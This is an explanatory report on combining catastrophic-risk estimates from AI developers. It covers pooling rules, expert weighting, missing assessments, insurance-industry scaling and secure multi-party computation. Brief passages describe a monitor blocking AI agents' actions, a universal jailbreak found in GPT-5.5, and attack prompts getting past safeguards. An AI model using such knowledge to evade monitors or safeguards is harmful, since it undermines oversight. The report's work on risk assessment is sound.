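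Mint reports that about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people.

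If another developer blocked one decision in 10,000, its agents might be worse behaved or its monitor might be stricter. An anchor could help to separate these explanations: both developers would run their monitors on the same set of recorded agent actions, with some violations planted among them. If the second developer's monitor blocked five times as many of the harmless actions, that developer's higher blocking rate would be only weak evidence that its agents behaved worse.

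## Choosing the rule that combines the estimates

In the earlier example, developers A, B and D estimated a 1%, 2% and 0.5% chance, respectively, that their own models would contribute to a severe biological event over the coming year, while C gave no figure. Once estimates like these are on a common scale, the right way to combine them depends on the question being asked.

| Question | Rule | Answer |
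|---|---|---|
| How large is a typical developer's risk? | Average | 1.17% |
| How large is the riskiest developer's risk? | Largest figure | 2% |
| How likely is at least one event, if the events are independent? | 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995) | 3.47% |
| How likely is at least one event, if their dependence is unknown? | From the largest figure to the sum | 2% to 3.5% |

To measure the danger the industry poses, a government needs the chance of at least one event. The average of the developers' risks can fall even as that chance rises. If another developer entered the market with a risk of 0.1%, the average would fall from 1.17% to 0.9%, although the public would face slightly more risk.

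To calculate the industry total, an analyst starts with the chance that nothing happens, which is 99% for A, 98% for B and 99.5% for D. If the events are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the others, the chance that none of them happens is the product of these figures, 96.53%. The chance of at least one event is therefore 3.47%.

Without independence, the answer depends on how much the events overlap. It would be 2% if A's and D's events could happen only in years when B's did too. It would be 3.5%, the sum of the figures, if no two could happen in the same year, perhaps because only one group in the world was capable of an attack and it would use only one developer's model. For any probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*,

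largest *pᵢ* ≤ chance of at least one event ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*.

The range is narrow here because there are only three figures and one of them makes up most of the total. For twelve developers with a risk of 1% each, the range would be 1% to 12%, and assuming independence would give 11.4%. Knowing how the developers' risks are connected therefore matters more when more developers take part.

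### Shared causes and shared errors

The most obvious connection is a shared weakness. If developers protect their models in similar ways, a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat the others' too. Suppose that 0.4 percentage points of each developer's risk come from a trick that would cause events involving all three companies' models. The chance of at least one event falls from 3.47% to about 2.7%, but the chance that all three developers have an event in the same year rises from one in a million to one in 250. An emergency service that can handle only one disaster at a time would therefore be reckless to assume independence, although the assumption is cautious for somebody who wants to know whether anything will happen.

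One attacker might also use several models, perhaps A's for planning and B's for troubleshooting. Both developers would be right to include that attack in their estimates, but adding the estimates would count it twice. Attackers can also switch models, so if B improves its safeguards, its own risk may fall by more than the industry's because some of the people it turns away will try A's model instead. An analyst can correct for these effects only by knowing which attacks each developer included.

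The range of 2% to 3.5% allows for any connection between the events, but it assumes that the three figures are correct. An error shared by the assessors can put the true chance well above that range. If all three developers rely on the same test, and that test halves their estimates, the true figures are 2%, 4% and 1%. The chance of at least one event is then 6.9% if the events are independent.

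Extra assessors don't help much with shared errors, even when they all assess the same thing. If their errors are equally large on average and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* assessors are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten assessors are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them would ever be worth more than two. A second kind of test may therefore be more useful than eight more organisations running the first.

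### Two estimates of one risk

Suppose two institutes assess the same model, and one puts the yearly chance of a severe event at 1% while the other says 10%. The simplest way to find a figure in between is linear pooling, a weighted average:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂, where the weights add up to 1.

With equal weights the result is 5.5%. Logarithmic pooling instead averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to multiplying the odds:

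*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁))^*w*₁ × (*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂))^*w*₂.

The odds are 1/99 and 1/9, so with equal weights the pooled odds are about 0.0335, which is a probability of 3.2%. The logarithmic rule is much more sensitive to low estimates than the linear rule. If the first institute had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear result would fall only slightly, to 5.0%, but the logarithmic result would drop to 0.33%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the logarithmic result zero, whatever the other institute's estimate.

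Each rule also has an inconsistency that the other avoids. Suppose both institutes learn of an incident that is ten times as likely when the severe event is coming as when it isn't. Their estimates rise to 9.2% and 52.6%, which average 30.9%. But averaging the original estimates first and then updating the resulting 5.5% gives 36.8%. Logarithmic pooling gives 25.1% in either order. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that when the order matters, a person who holds a relevant piece of information can influence the result by choosing when to disclose it. This is a concern when the parties hold confidential incident reports.

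With logarithmic pooling, the combined probability of an attack can depend on how attacks are divided into categories. Suppose both institutes put the chance of an attack at 10%, but the first divides this into 1% for a toxin and 9% for a virus, while the second has 9% for a toxin and 1% for a virus. Pooling the totals gives 10%. Pooling the toxin, the virus and "no attack" separately, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives about 3.1% for each kind of attack and 6.25% in total, even though both institutes put the total at 10%. Linear pooling gives 10% either way.

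The only formula that avoids both problems is the trivial one of always adopting the same assessor's opinion. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this conflict and cites critics who consider it unimportant, because a pooled figure isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. A body that uses logarithmic pooling should fix its categories before it sees the estimates, and one that uses linear pooling should set a date by which everyone must disclose new evidence.

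Dietrich and List explain that linear pooling also generally requires each assessor to have the same weight for every event, because otherwise the pooled probabilities may not add up correctly. So an analyst can't simply give one institute more weight on toxins and another more weight on viruses within the same assessment.

The logarithmic rule has some support from its track record. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites empirical work in which the rule performed very well on real forecasts. But neither rule accounts for where the estimates came from, which can matter more than the choice of rule.

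Suppose both institutes began at 1%, and each then found evidence that raised its estimate to 10%. Both averaging rules give 10%, which is correct if the institutes found the same evidence. If they found independent pieces of evidence, each piece multiplied the odds by 11, so someone with both should multiply the original odds by 121, which gives 55%. Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling and recommend it when assessors rely on private information. They recommend geometric (logarithmic) pooling when everyone has the same information, and find that linear pooling can be justified only as a fair procedure, not as the best use of evidence.

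Confidential assessments usually rest on both shared and private information, and Dietrich and List say neither approach is right in that case. Two reports of 10% could then justify a figure anywhere from 10% to 55%, depending on how much their evidence overlaps. This is a strong reason to collect at least each assessor's starting estimate and a list of its main sources, even if the details stay secret.

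### Weighting experts by their record

So far the institutes have had equal weights. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers, a method now called the Classical Model. Colson and Cooke (2017) describe how it works in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Each expert answers the questions of interest, plus ten or more calibration questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert typically gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

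An expert's score is their statistical accuracy multiplied by their informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff, and weights the others in proportion to their scores.

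Accuracy dominates the product because it varies so much. If one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness, and another scores 0.0005 and 3, the first gets 99.7% of the weight. In 33 studies between 2006 and 2015, the best accuracy score on a panel was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in those studies were statistically accurate.

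A fair test of the method must use questions that played no part in setting the weights. Colson and Cooke repeatedly set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting scored higher in 42. They also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. This made the gaps between good and bad experts much smaller, so the gaps in the real panels were very unlikely to be due to luck.

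Performance weighting mainly improves informativeness. On new questions, the performance-weighted results scored slightly lower on statistical accuracy than the equally weighted ones (an average of 0.43 against 0.54), but their ranges were considerably narrower. A regulator who mainly fears surprises might prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly and whether it works on new questions. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weighting performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach in two analyses. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting in the first, which covered 28 studies,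 but not in the second, which covered 40.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and half the tosses so far have been heads, so the experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one toss that came up tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combination gives tails a 32% chance instead of 50%. The analyst then tests the combination on the removed toss. The objection seems sound, but it doesn't establish how much these tests understate the method's value in real studies.

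Cooke is also a co-author of both of the larger evaluations, and their main measure of success is the same score that the method uses to set its weights. The benefit is more modest on a simpler measure, the error in the middle estimates, which Cooke and colleagues calculated for the 49 studies. Averaging the experts' best guesses produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Using equal weights instead of performance weights made the errors about 13% larger. More recently, Nane and Cooke found in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) that a different scoring rule could compete with the Classical Model.

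The proper way to combine ranges is to average the probabilities, not the endpoints. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a confident answer that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives weight to both ranges. In one American study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the middle of their combined distribution was close to the true number, 200.

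Calibration questions about AI would be easy to find. Assessors could predict a forthcoming model's score on a fixed test, or the number of safety incidents that developers will report next quarter. But somebody who predicts test scores well may know little about terrorists. The weights also make sense only when all the assessors answer the same question. If B's staff forecast better than A's, that would be no reason to give the risk from B's own models more weight in the industry total.

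### Panels that examine the disagreement

Earthquake specialists have little data and disagree strongly, and they have developed a different way to use experts. In the 1980s, two major studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States and got significantly different results. According to the NRC, disagreements between experts had led to disputes about how much shaking a plant should be designed to withstand. In the 1990s, the NRC, the US Department of Energy and an industry research institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure.

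The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describe four levels of study, each more expensive than the last. In a level 3 study, the sponsor pays for the work but can't intervene in the technical judgements. A team of evaluators first collects all the relevant data and theories, including those its members dislike. Participants review the data at the first workshop. At the second, proponents of rival theories defend them against questions from the team and each other. The evaluators then build a preliminary model, which they defend at a third workshop before a panel of independent reviewers who have followed the project from the start.

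At that point the team has to represent what the evidence can support, not vote or reach a consensus. Its model is usually a logic tree, in which each branch is a defensible theory with a weight. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.7 gives a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of dangerous shaking, and one with a weight of 0.3 gives 1 in 1,000. The weighted average is 3.7 in 10,000. The final report also shows both branches, so readers can see that most of the average comes from the less favoured theory. The NRC tells teams to leave out theories they consider indefensible, rather than include them with a tiny weight to please everyone.

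The guidelines include several precautions against bias. Early calculations should hide the actual level of hazard, for example by dividing every result by a reference value, so that the team can see which assumptions matter without steering towards an expected answer. Teams should also not document their preliminary models in detail, because people are reluctant to change something they have put effort into writing up.

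Operators of American nuclear plants used level 3 studies to reassess their earthquake hazards after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The NRC nevertheless says that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range of opinion. Confidence comes from the procedure and the reviewers' approval. Cooke's method at least produces a score that somebody can check, but it doesn't show why the experts disagree. The panel can find that out, and in the ammonia exercises doing so would have revealed the different pipe lengths before anyone averaged the results.

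For AI, a panel of this kind could produce one logic tree about potential attackers, which every developer would insert into its own assessment. A panel would be harder to use for a developer's own safeguards, because the procedure depends on experts challenging one another's evidence and on documentation that outsiders can follow.

### Why labels can't be averaged

All of these methods need numbers, or at least ranges. Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a table that turns ratings for likelihood and severity into an overall label such as "low", "medium" or "high". As with ranks, averaging these labels assumes equal gaps between them. If the labels count as 1, 2 and 3, "low" and "high" average to "medium". But if "high" starts at 10% and the estimates behind the two labels are 0.5% and 30%, their average is about 15%, which is still "high".

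Labels can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a "medium" likelihood runs from 1% to 10% and a "medium" severity from 100 to 1,000 deaths. A 1.1% chance of 110 deaths is medium for both, while a 0.9% chance of 900 deaths has a low likelihood and a medium severity. A risk matrix would rank the first higher, although the second has almost seven times the expected number of deaths. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyses such failures mathematically. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

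Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random guessing when likely hazards tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. For example, suppose a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, and rates a hazard "low" if both scores are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. If every hazard's two scores add up to 0.75, one with scores of 0.40 and 0.35 is "low", and its risk, the product of the scores, is 0.14. One with scores of 0.65 and 0.10 is "medium", but its risk is only 0.065. Every medium hazard on that line has a lower risk than every low one, so guessing at random which of the two is riskier would be more accurate than using the matrix.

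Colouring the cells better can't solve this. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's theorem on when a matrix agrees with the underlying numbers. Even under weak conditions, such as requiring every "high" risk to be larger than every "low" one, every hazard in the least likely band must get the lowest rating, however severe it is. This is because the band extends down to a likelihood of zero, so each of its cells includes some negligible risks. Most assessors would place AI catastrophes in that band, so this is a serious flaw for anyone concerned with them.

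Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but finds them useful for keeping a workshop on track and directing decision-makers to the highest priorities. A single organisation can use a matrix for these purposes without adding up the results.

If an organisation will disclose only a label, an analyst can still use it, provided the label stands for a published range of probabilities. Suppose "low" means 0.1% to 1% and "medium" means 1% to 10%. If A and D report "low" and B reports "medium", the chance of at least one event is between 1% and 12%. The developers' actual figures would have narrowed that to between 2% and 3.5%.

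## Dealing with gaps in what was assessed

All the industry totals so far leave out developer C, which has the same effect as recording its risk as zero. Other kinds of gap are less obvious. The invented table below adds two more hazards and the date of each assessment to the example.

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% (June) | 3% (January, model since replaced) | Not assessed |
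| B | 2% (June) | 1% (June) | 0.5% (June) |
| C | Did not take part | Did not take part | Did not take part |
| D | 0.5% (June) | "Low" (June, one public test) | Not assessed |

C is missing from the combined assessment, and only B assessed loss of control. A's figure for cyberattacks describes a model that A no longer uses. D's "low" for cyberattacks is the easiest gap to overlook because the cell is filled in. If B spent weeks on its figure and D ran a single public test, D's assessment is much shallower than B's, even though both appear under the same heading.

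Real assessments have all of these gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found no data on automated AI research in xAI's evaluations. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, an omission that thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls odd.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of a shallow assessment. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body within NIST, and Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the two organisations could run only some of their tests. They estimated its overall cyber capability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, while other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas. They disclosed this and gave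 Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval, and anyone pooling the results would need both.

An analyst tidying up such a table should never change "not assessed" to "low", which means that someone looked and found little. If they did, loss of control would look like the lowest risk in the table, because hardly anyone had studied it. A regulator would then send its inspectors elsewhere, and nobody would find the mistake.

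CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) handles gaps more carefully. It prints "N/A" where a comparison model has no result on a hacking benchmark, and it marks another score as an estimate from a subset of the tasks. It also records that Z.ai, the Chinese developer, had published coding results for its model but none for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

### Bounds for a missing estimate

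If an analyst treats C's blank as zero, the chance of at least one biological event is 3.5%, assuming the events are independent. Suppose everyone agrees that C's risk is at most 5%, perhaps because an expert panel has estimated that a model like C's would pose that much risk with no safeguards. If C's risk is 5%, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (0.965 × 0.95), or 8.3%. The industry total is therefore between 3.5% and 8.3% if the other three figures are right, but the range doesn't show which values inside it are more likely.

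Even so, a regulator that would step in at 10% can leave C's figure for later, because no permitted value would take the total that high. A regulator with a limit of 3% can also act now. With a limit of 5%, the decision depends on C's risk, but the regulator only needs to know whether that risk is above about 1.6%, the point at which the total passes 5%. C may be more willing to answer that question than to disclose its estimate.

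The range widens quickly as more developers' figures are missing. With three more silent developers like C, each with a ceiling of 5%, it would be 3.5% to 21%, which is too wide for most decisions. The range also depends heavily on the ceiling. If C's ceiling were 20% instead of 5%, the top of the original range would rise from 8.3% to 23%, and with no ceiling it would be 100%. A range based on a ceiling picked for convenience therefore means very little. In that case, getting C's figure or testing C's models should come before refining the rule for combining figures.

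### Why silence is rarely random

The analyst could instead fill C's blank with the average of the other three, 1.17%, which gives an industry total of 4.6%. This assumes that C resembles the developers that answered. But a company has more reason to withhold a bad result than a good one, so the missing risks will tend to be larger than the reported ones.

Suppose five of ten developers each have a 0.5% risk and the other five each have a 3% risk. All of the safer ones report, but only two of the riskier ones do. The reported figures average 1.2%, while the true average is 1.75%. The table shows the chance of at least one event under each way of handling the three missing figures.

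| Treatment of the blanks | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 8.2% |
| Fill in the average of the reported figures | 11.5% |
| Use the true figures | 16.3% |

Filling gaps with the average recovers less than half of the missing risk. It also removes the blanks that would have shown readers where data was missing.

The AI Safety Index has an example of data that aren't missing at random. It surveyed the nine companies it grades, and the five that answered have the five highest overall grades. On the index's scale, where a C is worth 2 points, those five average 1.83 and the other four average 0.58. Looking only at the companies that answered would therefore give a much better impression of the industry than the full average of 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the survey itself, since answers give the graders more evidence and taking part is one of the 37 indicators.

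However, silence doesn't prove that a company has something to hide. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit transparency reports in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, was among those that left Stanford's researchers to prepare the report. Anthropic and Mistral had both prepared their own reports in 2024, so a change in either company's score may partly reflect the change in who prepared the report.

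Graders also sometimes fill gaps in the evidence about a company with information about its circumstances, such as the regulation it operates under. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework and that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Such ratings may be a reasonable guess about Chinese companies as a group, but they can't distinguish a careful company from a careless one under the same regulator.

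Sometimes readers can't tell how many gaps a report has. Four companies took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The terms allowed any company to withdraw silently, so the published list of participants doesn't show whether a fifth company started and then left.

An analyst who suspects that parties with missing assessments are riskier than average can at least show how much this would change the industry total. If C's risk were one, two or three times the average of the others, the total would be 4.6%, 5.7% or 6.8%. Recording why each cell is blank also helps, because a developer that refused to answer deserves more suspicion than one that nobody asked.

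### How PERILS estimates an industry's losses

Insurers have to deal with missing data after every large storm. They want to know what the storm cost the whole industry, but each insurer treats its own claims as confidential and some never report them. PERILS, a Zurich company set up in 2009 and owned by ten firms, mostly insurers and reinsurers, produces industry-wide totals. By 2019 it was receiving data from more than 150 insurers, who accounted for 68% of property insurance premiums in the 16 countries it then covered. PERILS (2026) reports that it now covers 21 markets.

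Each insurer signs a contract and reports its sums insured (the value its policies cover) by geographical zone and type of property. After a storm, it reports its losses in the same form. PERILS anonymises the data, checks their quality and completeness, adds them to the totals for each zone and deletes the originals. None of its shareholders can see what an individual insurer submitted. But PERILS doesn't audit the figures, so a plausible mistake could get through.

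PERILS then scales the losses up to the whole market:

industry loss = reported loss / share of the market covered.

If insurers with 75% of the sums insured for homes in a zone report losses of €20 million, the estimated loss for all homes there is €20 million / 0.75, or €26.7 million.

The first two estimates, due within six weeks and three months of the storm, use a single market share for each country. The later ones, at six and twelve months, use a separate share for each zone and type of property. If the reporting insurers have 75% of the national market but only 50% of the market in the valley that flooded, using the national share gives an estimate of €26.7 million, while using the valley's share gives a better estimate of €40 million. For one European windstorm in January 2018, the total rose 13%, from €1,475 million in the first estimate to €1,672 million in the fourth.

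Where too few insurers report for simple scaling to be enough, PERILS adjusts the result by judgement, using sources such as weather data and information from local authorities. It also uses estimates of market growth to adjust old figures for sums insured to a common date. It generally publishes no loss for small events, such as a windstorm that costs less than €300 million in a single country. But it gives every event a status, so users can tell a loss below the threshold from one still under investigation. A table of AI risks could label its blanks in a similar way.

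PCS, a comparable American service, treats one part of the market differently. Artemis, a news site about catastrophe insurance, reports that PCS scales the losses of "admitted" (state-licensed) insurers by their market share in each state and line of business. For other insurers, it looks at how recent losses were split between the two groups. This lets PCS allow for possible differences between the insurers that reported and those without data.

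### Why market share is a poor guide to AI risk

Scaling works for storms because the same wind does similar damage to similar houses, whoever insures them. An insurer's share of the sums insured in a zone is therefore a good guide to its share of the losses there. Errors can also average out, since the 44 events PERILS had covered by 2019 involved about 350,000 claims each.

An AI developer's market share has no such connection to its share of catastrophic risk. If A, B and D had 75% of the market, the insurers' method would scale the sum of their risks from 3.5% to 4.7%, assigning C a risk of 1.2% even if C had no safeguards. There is also nothing to average out in a single severe event, because most of the industry's risk may come from one developer.

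Revenue can be very misleading, as it is for Z.ai. The company earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, which is very little for a company with a leading model. Yet CAISI found that the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, run it without paying Z.ai and remove its safeguards, so sales don't measure how widely people use it or what they use it for.

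Models that a company keeps for itself have no market share, but they still pose risks through what they do inside the company or if someone steals them. A better scaling method would use a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the number of people with access to it, but experts would first have to estimate how much each factor changes the risk.

### Unreleased models and old reports

Assessments that cover only released models can also miss the most relevant abilities. On Anthropic's general capability index, the internal Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's other leading models. The second result matters most to someone worried about AI speeding up AI research.

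Leaving out internal models can also distort trends. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, discusses one estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Including internal models raised that estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

Even a report that covers internal models will be somewhat out of date when it appears. The Next Web notes that Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, a month after the coverage date. By thezvi's estimate, a month of progress can be as large as Model 2's lead on the index. Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months, so its latest report could describe the company as it was seven months earlier.

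Companies' assessments are out of date by different amounts, which becomes a problem when they are pooled. METR's pilot avoided this by assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. Its next assessment covered only Anthropic, using data from mid-August to late October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also judged that the company's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

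Comparing this new result for Anthropic with the March results for the other three would make Anthropic look worse, partly because METR had assessed it more recently. It would be unfortunate to penalise Anthropic for letting METR assess it again.

PERILS corrects for old data by assuming steady growth, but AI capabilities don't always grow steadily. thezvi describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several ordinary releases, and an adjustment based on the earlier trend would have missed most of it. Using a shared assessment date is safer than adjusting old assessments. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its public release.

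The assessment date alone isn't enough if a developer changes the model between testing and release. In tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. In such a case, a shared risk profile should record the jailbreak against the version UK AISI tested and mark the released version's safeguards as unverified.

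### Testing models without the developer's help

Outsiders can fill some gaps themselves, because a developer that shares no assessment may still have released its models. METR lists 15 reports on models and labels three of them, all on Chinese models, "No company involvement". For *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR tested a copy of the model hosted by another company and found dangerous autonomous capabilities about equal to those of an older model, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

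CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It had to choose settings from public information, so it followed Z.ai's recommendations and used the lower-precision version that Z.ai seemed to offer its users. Mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had published. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it hadn't weakened the model by accident.

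The work was worth doing. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, but the model performed significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test written by CAISI.

Such results need the same care as developers' own. In the joint report on Kimi K3, that model scored 32% on a hacking benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's report two weeks earlier had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark. Comparing Kimi K3's score from the joint report with GLM-5.2's score from the earlier one would widen the gap from 8 points to almost 11.

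Testing without the developer's cooperation works best for models that anyone can download. CAISI measured the capabilities of leading American models using non-public versions with some safeguards switched off. Testers without access to such versions would see more refusals, and they can't test an unreleased model at all.

An outside test of developer C might help a lot. If it persuaded the experts to lower C's ceiling from 5% to 1%, the range for the industry would narrow to between 3.5% and 4.4%, and a regulator with a limit of 5% could conclude that the risk was below it. The experts would have to allow for abilities the testers had missed. They would also have to be confident that C had no stronger model in internal use, which would require C's cooperation.

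## Computing a joint result without revealing the inputs

A developer like C might add its estimate to an industry total if nobody else could see the figure. A trusted intermediary could publish only the total, but it might leak the estimates or lose them to hackers. Secure multi-party computation makes the intermediary unnecessary. The parties exchange numbers that look random, and only the final result is meaningful. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that this is possible in principle for any calculation a computer can do, and addition is simple enough that three people could do it this way on paper.

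### Splitting a number into shares

Suppose A, B and D want the sum of their estimates of 1%, 2% and 0.5%. They write these in tenths of a percentage point, as 10, 20 and 5. Each developer splits its number into three shares that add up to it modulo 100, so only the last two digits of the sum count. A picks 37 and 81 at random. These add up to 118, so A needs a third share of 92 to reach 210, which ends in 10. B and D do the same, and each developer gives one share to each of three holders.

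| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 37 | 81 | 92 | 10 |
| B's shares | 55 | 14 | 51 | 20 |
| D's shares | 70 | 66 | 69 | 5 |
| Published by the holder | 62 | 61 | 12 | 35 |

Each holder adds up its column and publishes the last two digits. The three published numbers add up to 135, and keeping the last two digits again gives a total of 35, or 3.5%. This total is correct because the nine shares have the same sum whether added by row or by column.

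No holder has learned an input. Even if the first two compared A's shares, 37 and 81, they would learn nothing about A's estimate, because the missing share could be any value. A third share of 92 makes the estimate 10, while a third share of 32 would make it 50. This secrecy doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so a faster computer wouldn't help a snooper. However, the developers need private channels for sending the shares. If all three holders combined all their shares, they could work out every estimate. The developers can prevent that by acting as the holders, with each keeping one of its own shares.

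The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. With a modulus of 100 and percentages counted in tenths, a true total of 10.3% would come out as 0.3%, and nobody would notice the error.

The sum of 3.5% is only an upper limit on the chance of at least one event. To get the chance itself, assuming the events are independent, each developer first converts its probability *p* to −ln(1 − *p*), because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. In millionths, the three inputs become 10,050, 20,203 and 5,013. The developers add them as before, with a larger modulus, and get 35,266. Anyone can convert this back:

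1 − e^(−0.035266) = 3.47%,

which is the figure the developers would have got by sharing their estimates openly. They can also count things by submitting ones and zeros, for example to find out how many of them have a risk above 1%. Finding the largest estimate takes a more complicated protocol, because it has to compare numbers without revealing them.

### A protocol for banks

*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed using such techniques to watch for financial crises. Before 2010, even the insurer AIG and the bank Lehman Brothers did not have to tell any regulator how heavily they had borrowed. Industry totals might have given some warning of the 2007–2009 crisis. But financial firms can rarely patent their methods, so they keep them secret, and publishing each firm's positions would have helped its competitors.

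In Abbe and colleagues' protocol for sums, each pair of firms first exchanges random numbers in private. Each firm then adds the random numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the ones it gave out, and publishes the result. Every random number is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel in the total. In the paper's example, three firms with secrets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 publish 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. These add up to 3.6, which is 0.6 modulo 3, the sum of the secrets. The protocol needs only two rounds of messages, and Abbe and colleagues expect it to run very quickly even with several thousand participants. They demonstrated it on the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010, using figures that were already public.

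They also give protocols for correlations, which would show whether two firms' positions tend to move together. These require multiplying one firm's secret numbers by another's. If each number is the sum of three shares, their product is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃),

which expands into nine smaller products. One version of the protocol divides these between the two firms and a helper with no data of its own, so that nobody holds all three shares of somebody else's number.

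AI developers could use a joint computation to find out how much their models' weaknesses overlap, which has a large effect on the industry's risk. Suppose two developers try the same 1,000 attack prompts on their own models, and each finds that 100 get past its safeguards. If the weaknesses were unrelated, about ten prompts would defeat both. If the joint computation gave 80, a regulator would know that the safeguards tend to fail together, without either developer disclosing which prompts worked.

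The security proofs assume that every firm follows the protocol and that none collude. The last firm to publish has already seen the others' numbers, so if it cheats, it can choose its own to produce any total it likes. The firms can prevent this by all submitting their numbers in sealed form before anyone opens them.

### The SCRAM pilot

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried this kind of computation on confidential data from real companies. Companies rarely disclose what cyberattacks cost them, so nobody knows which failures are the most expensive. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presents a platform that lets companies pool such data without showing it to one another or to the researchers. The name stands for Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement.

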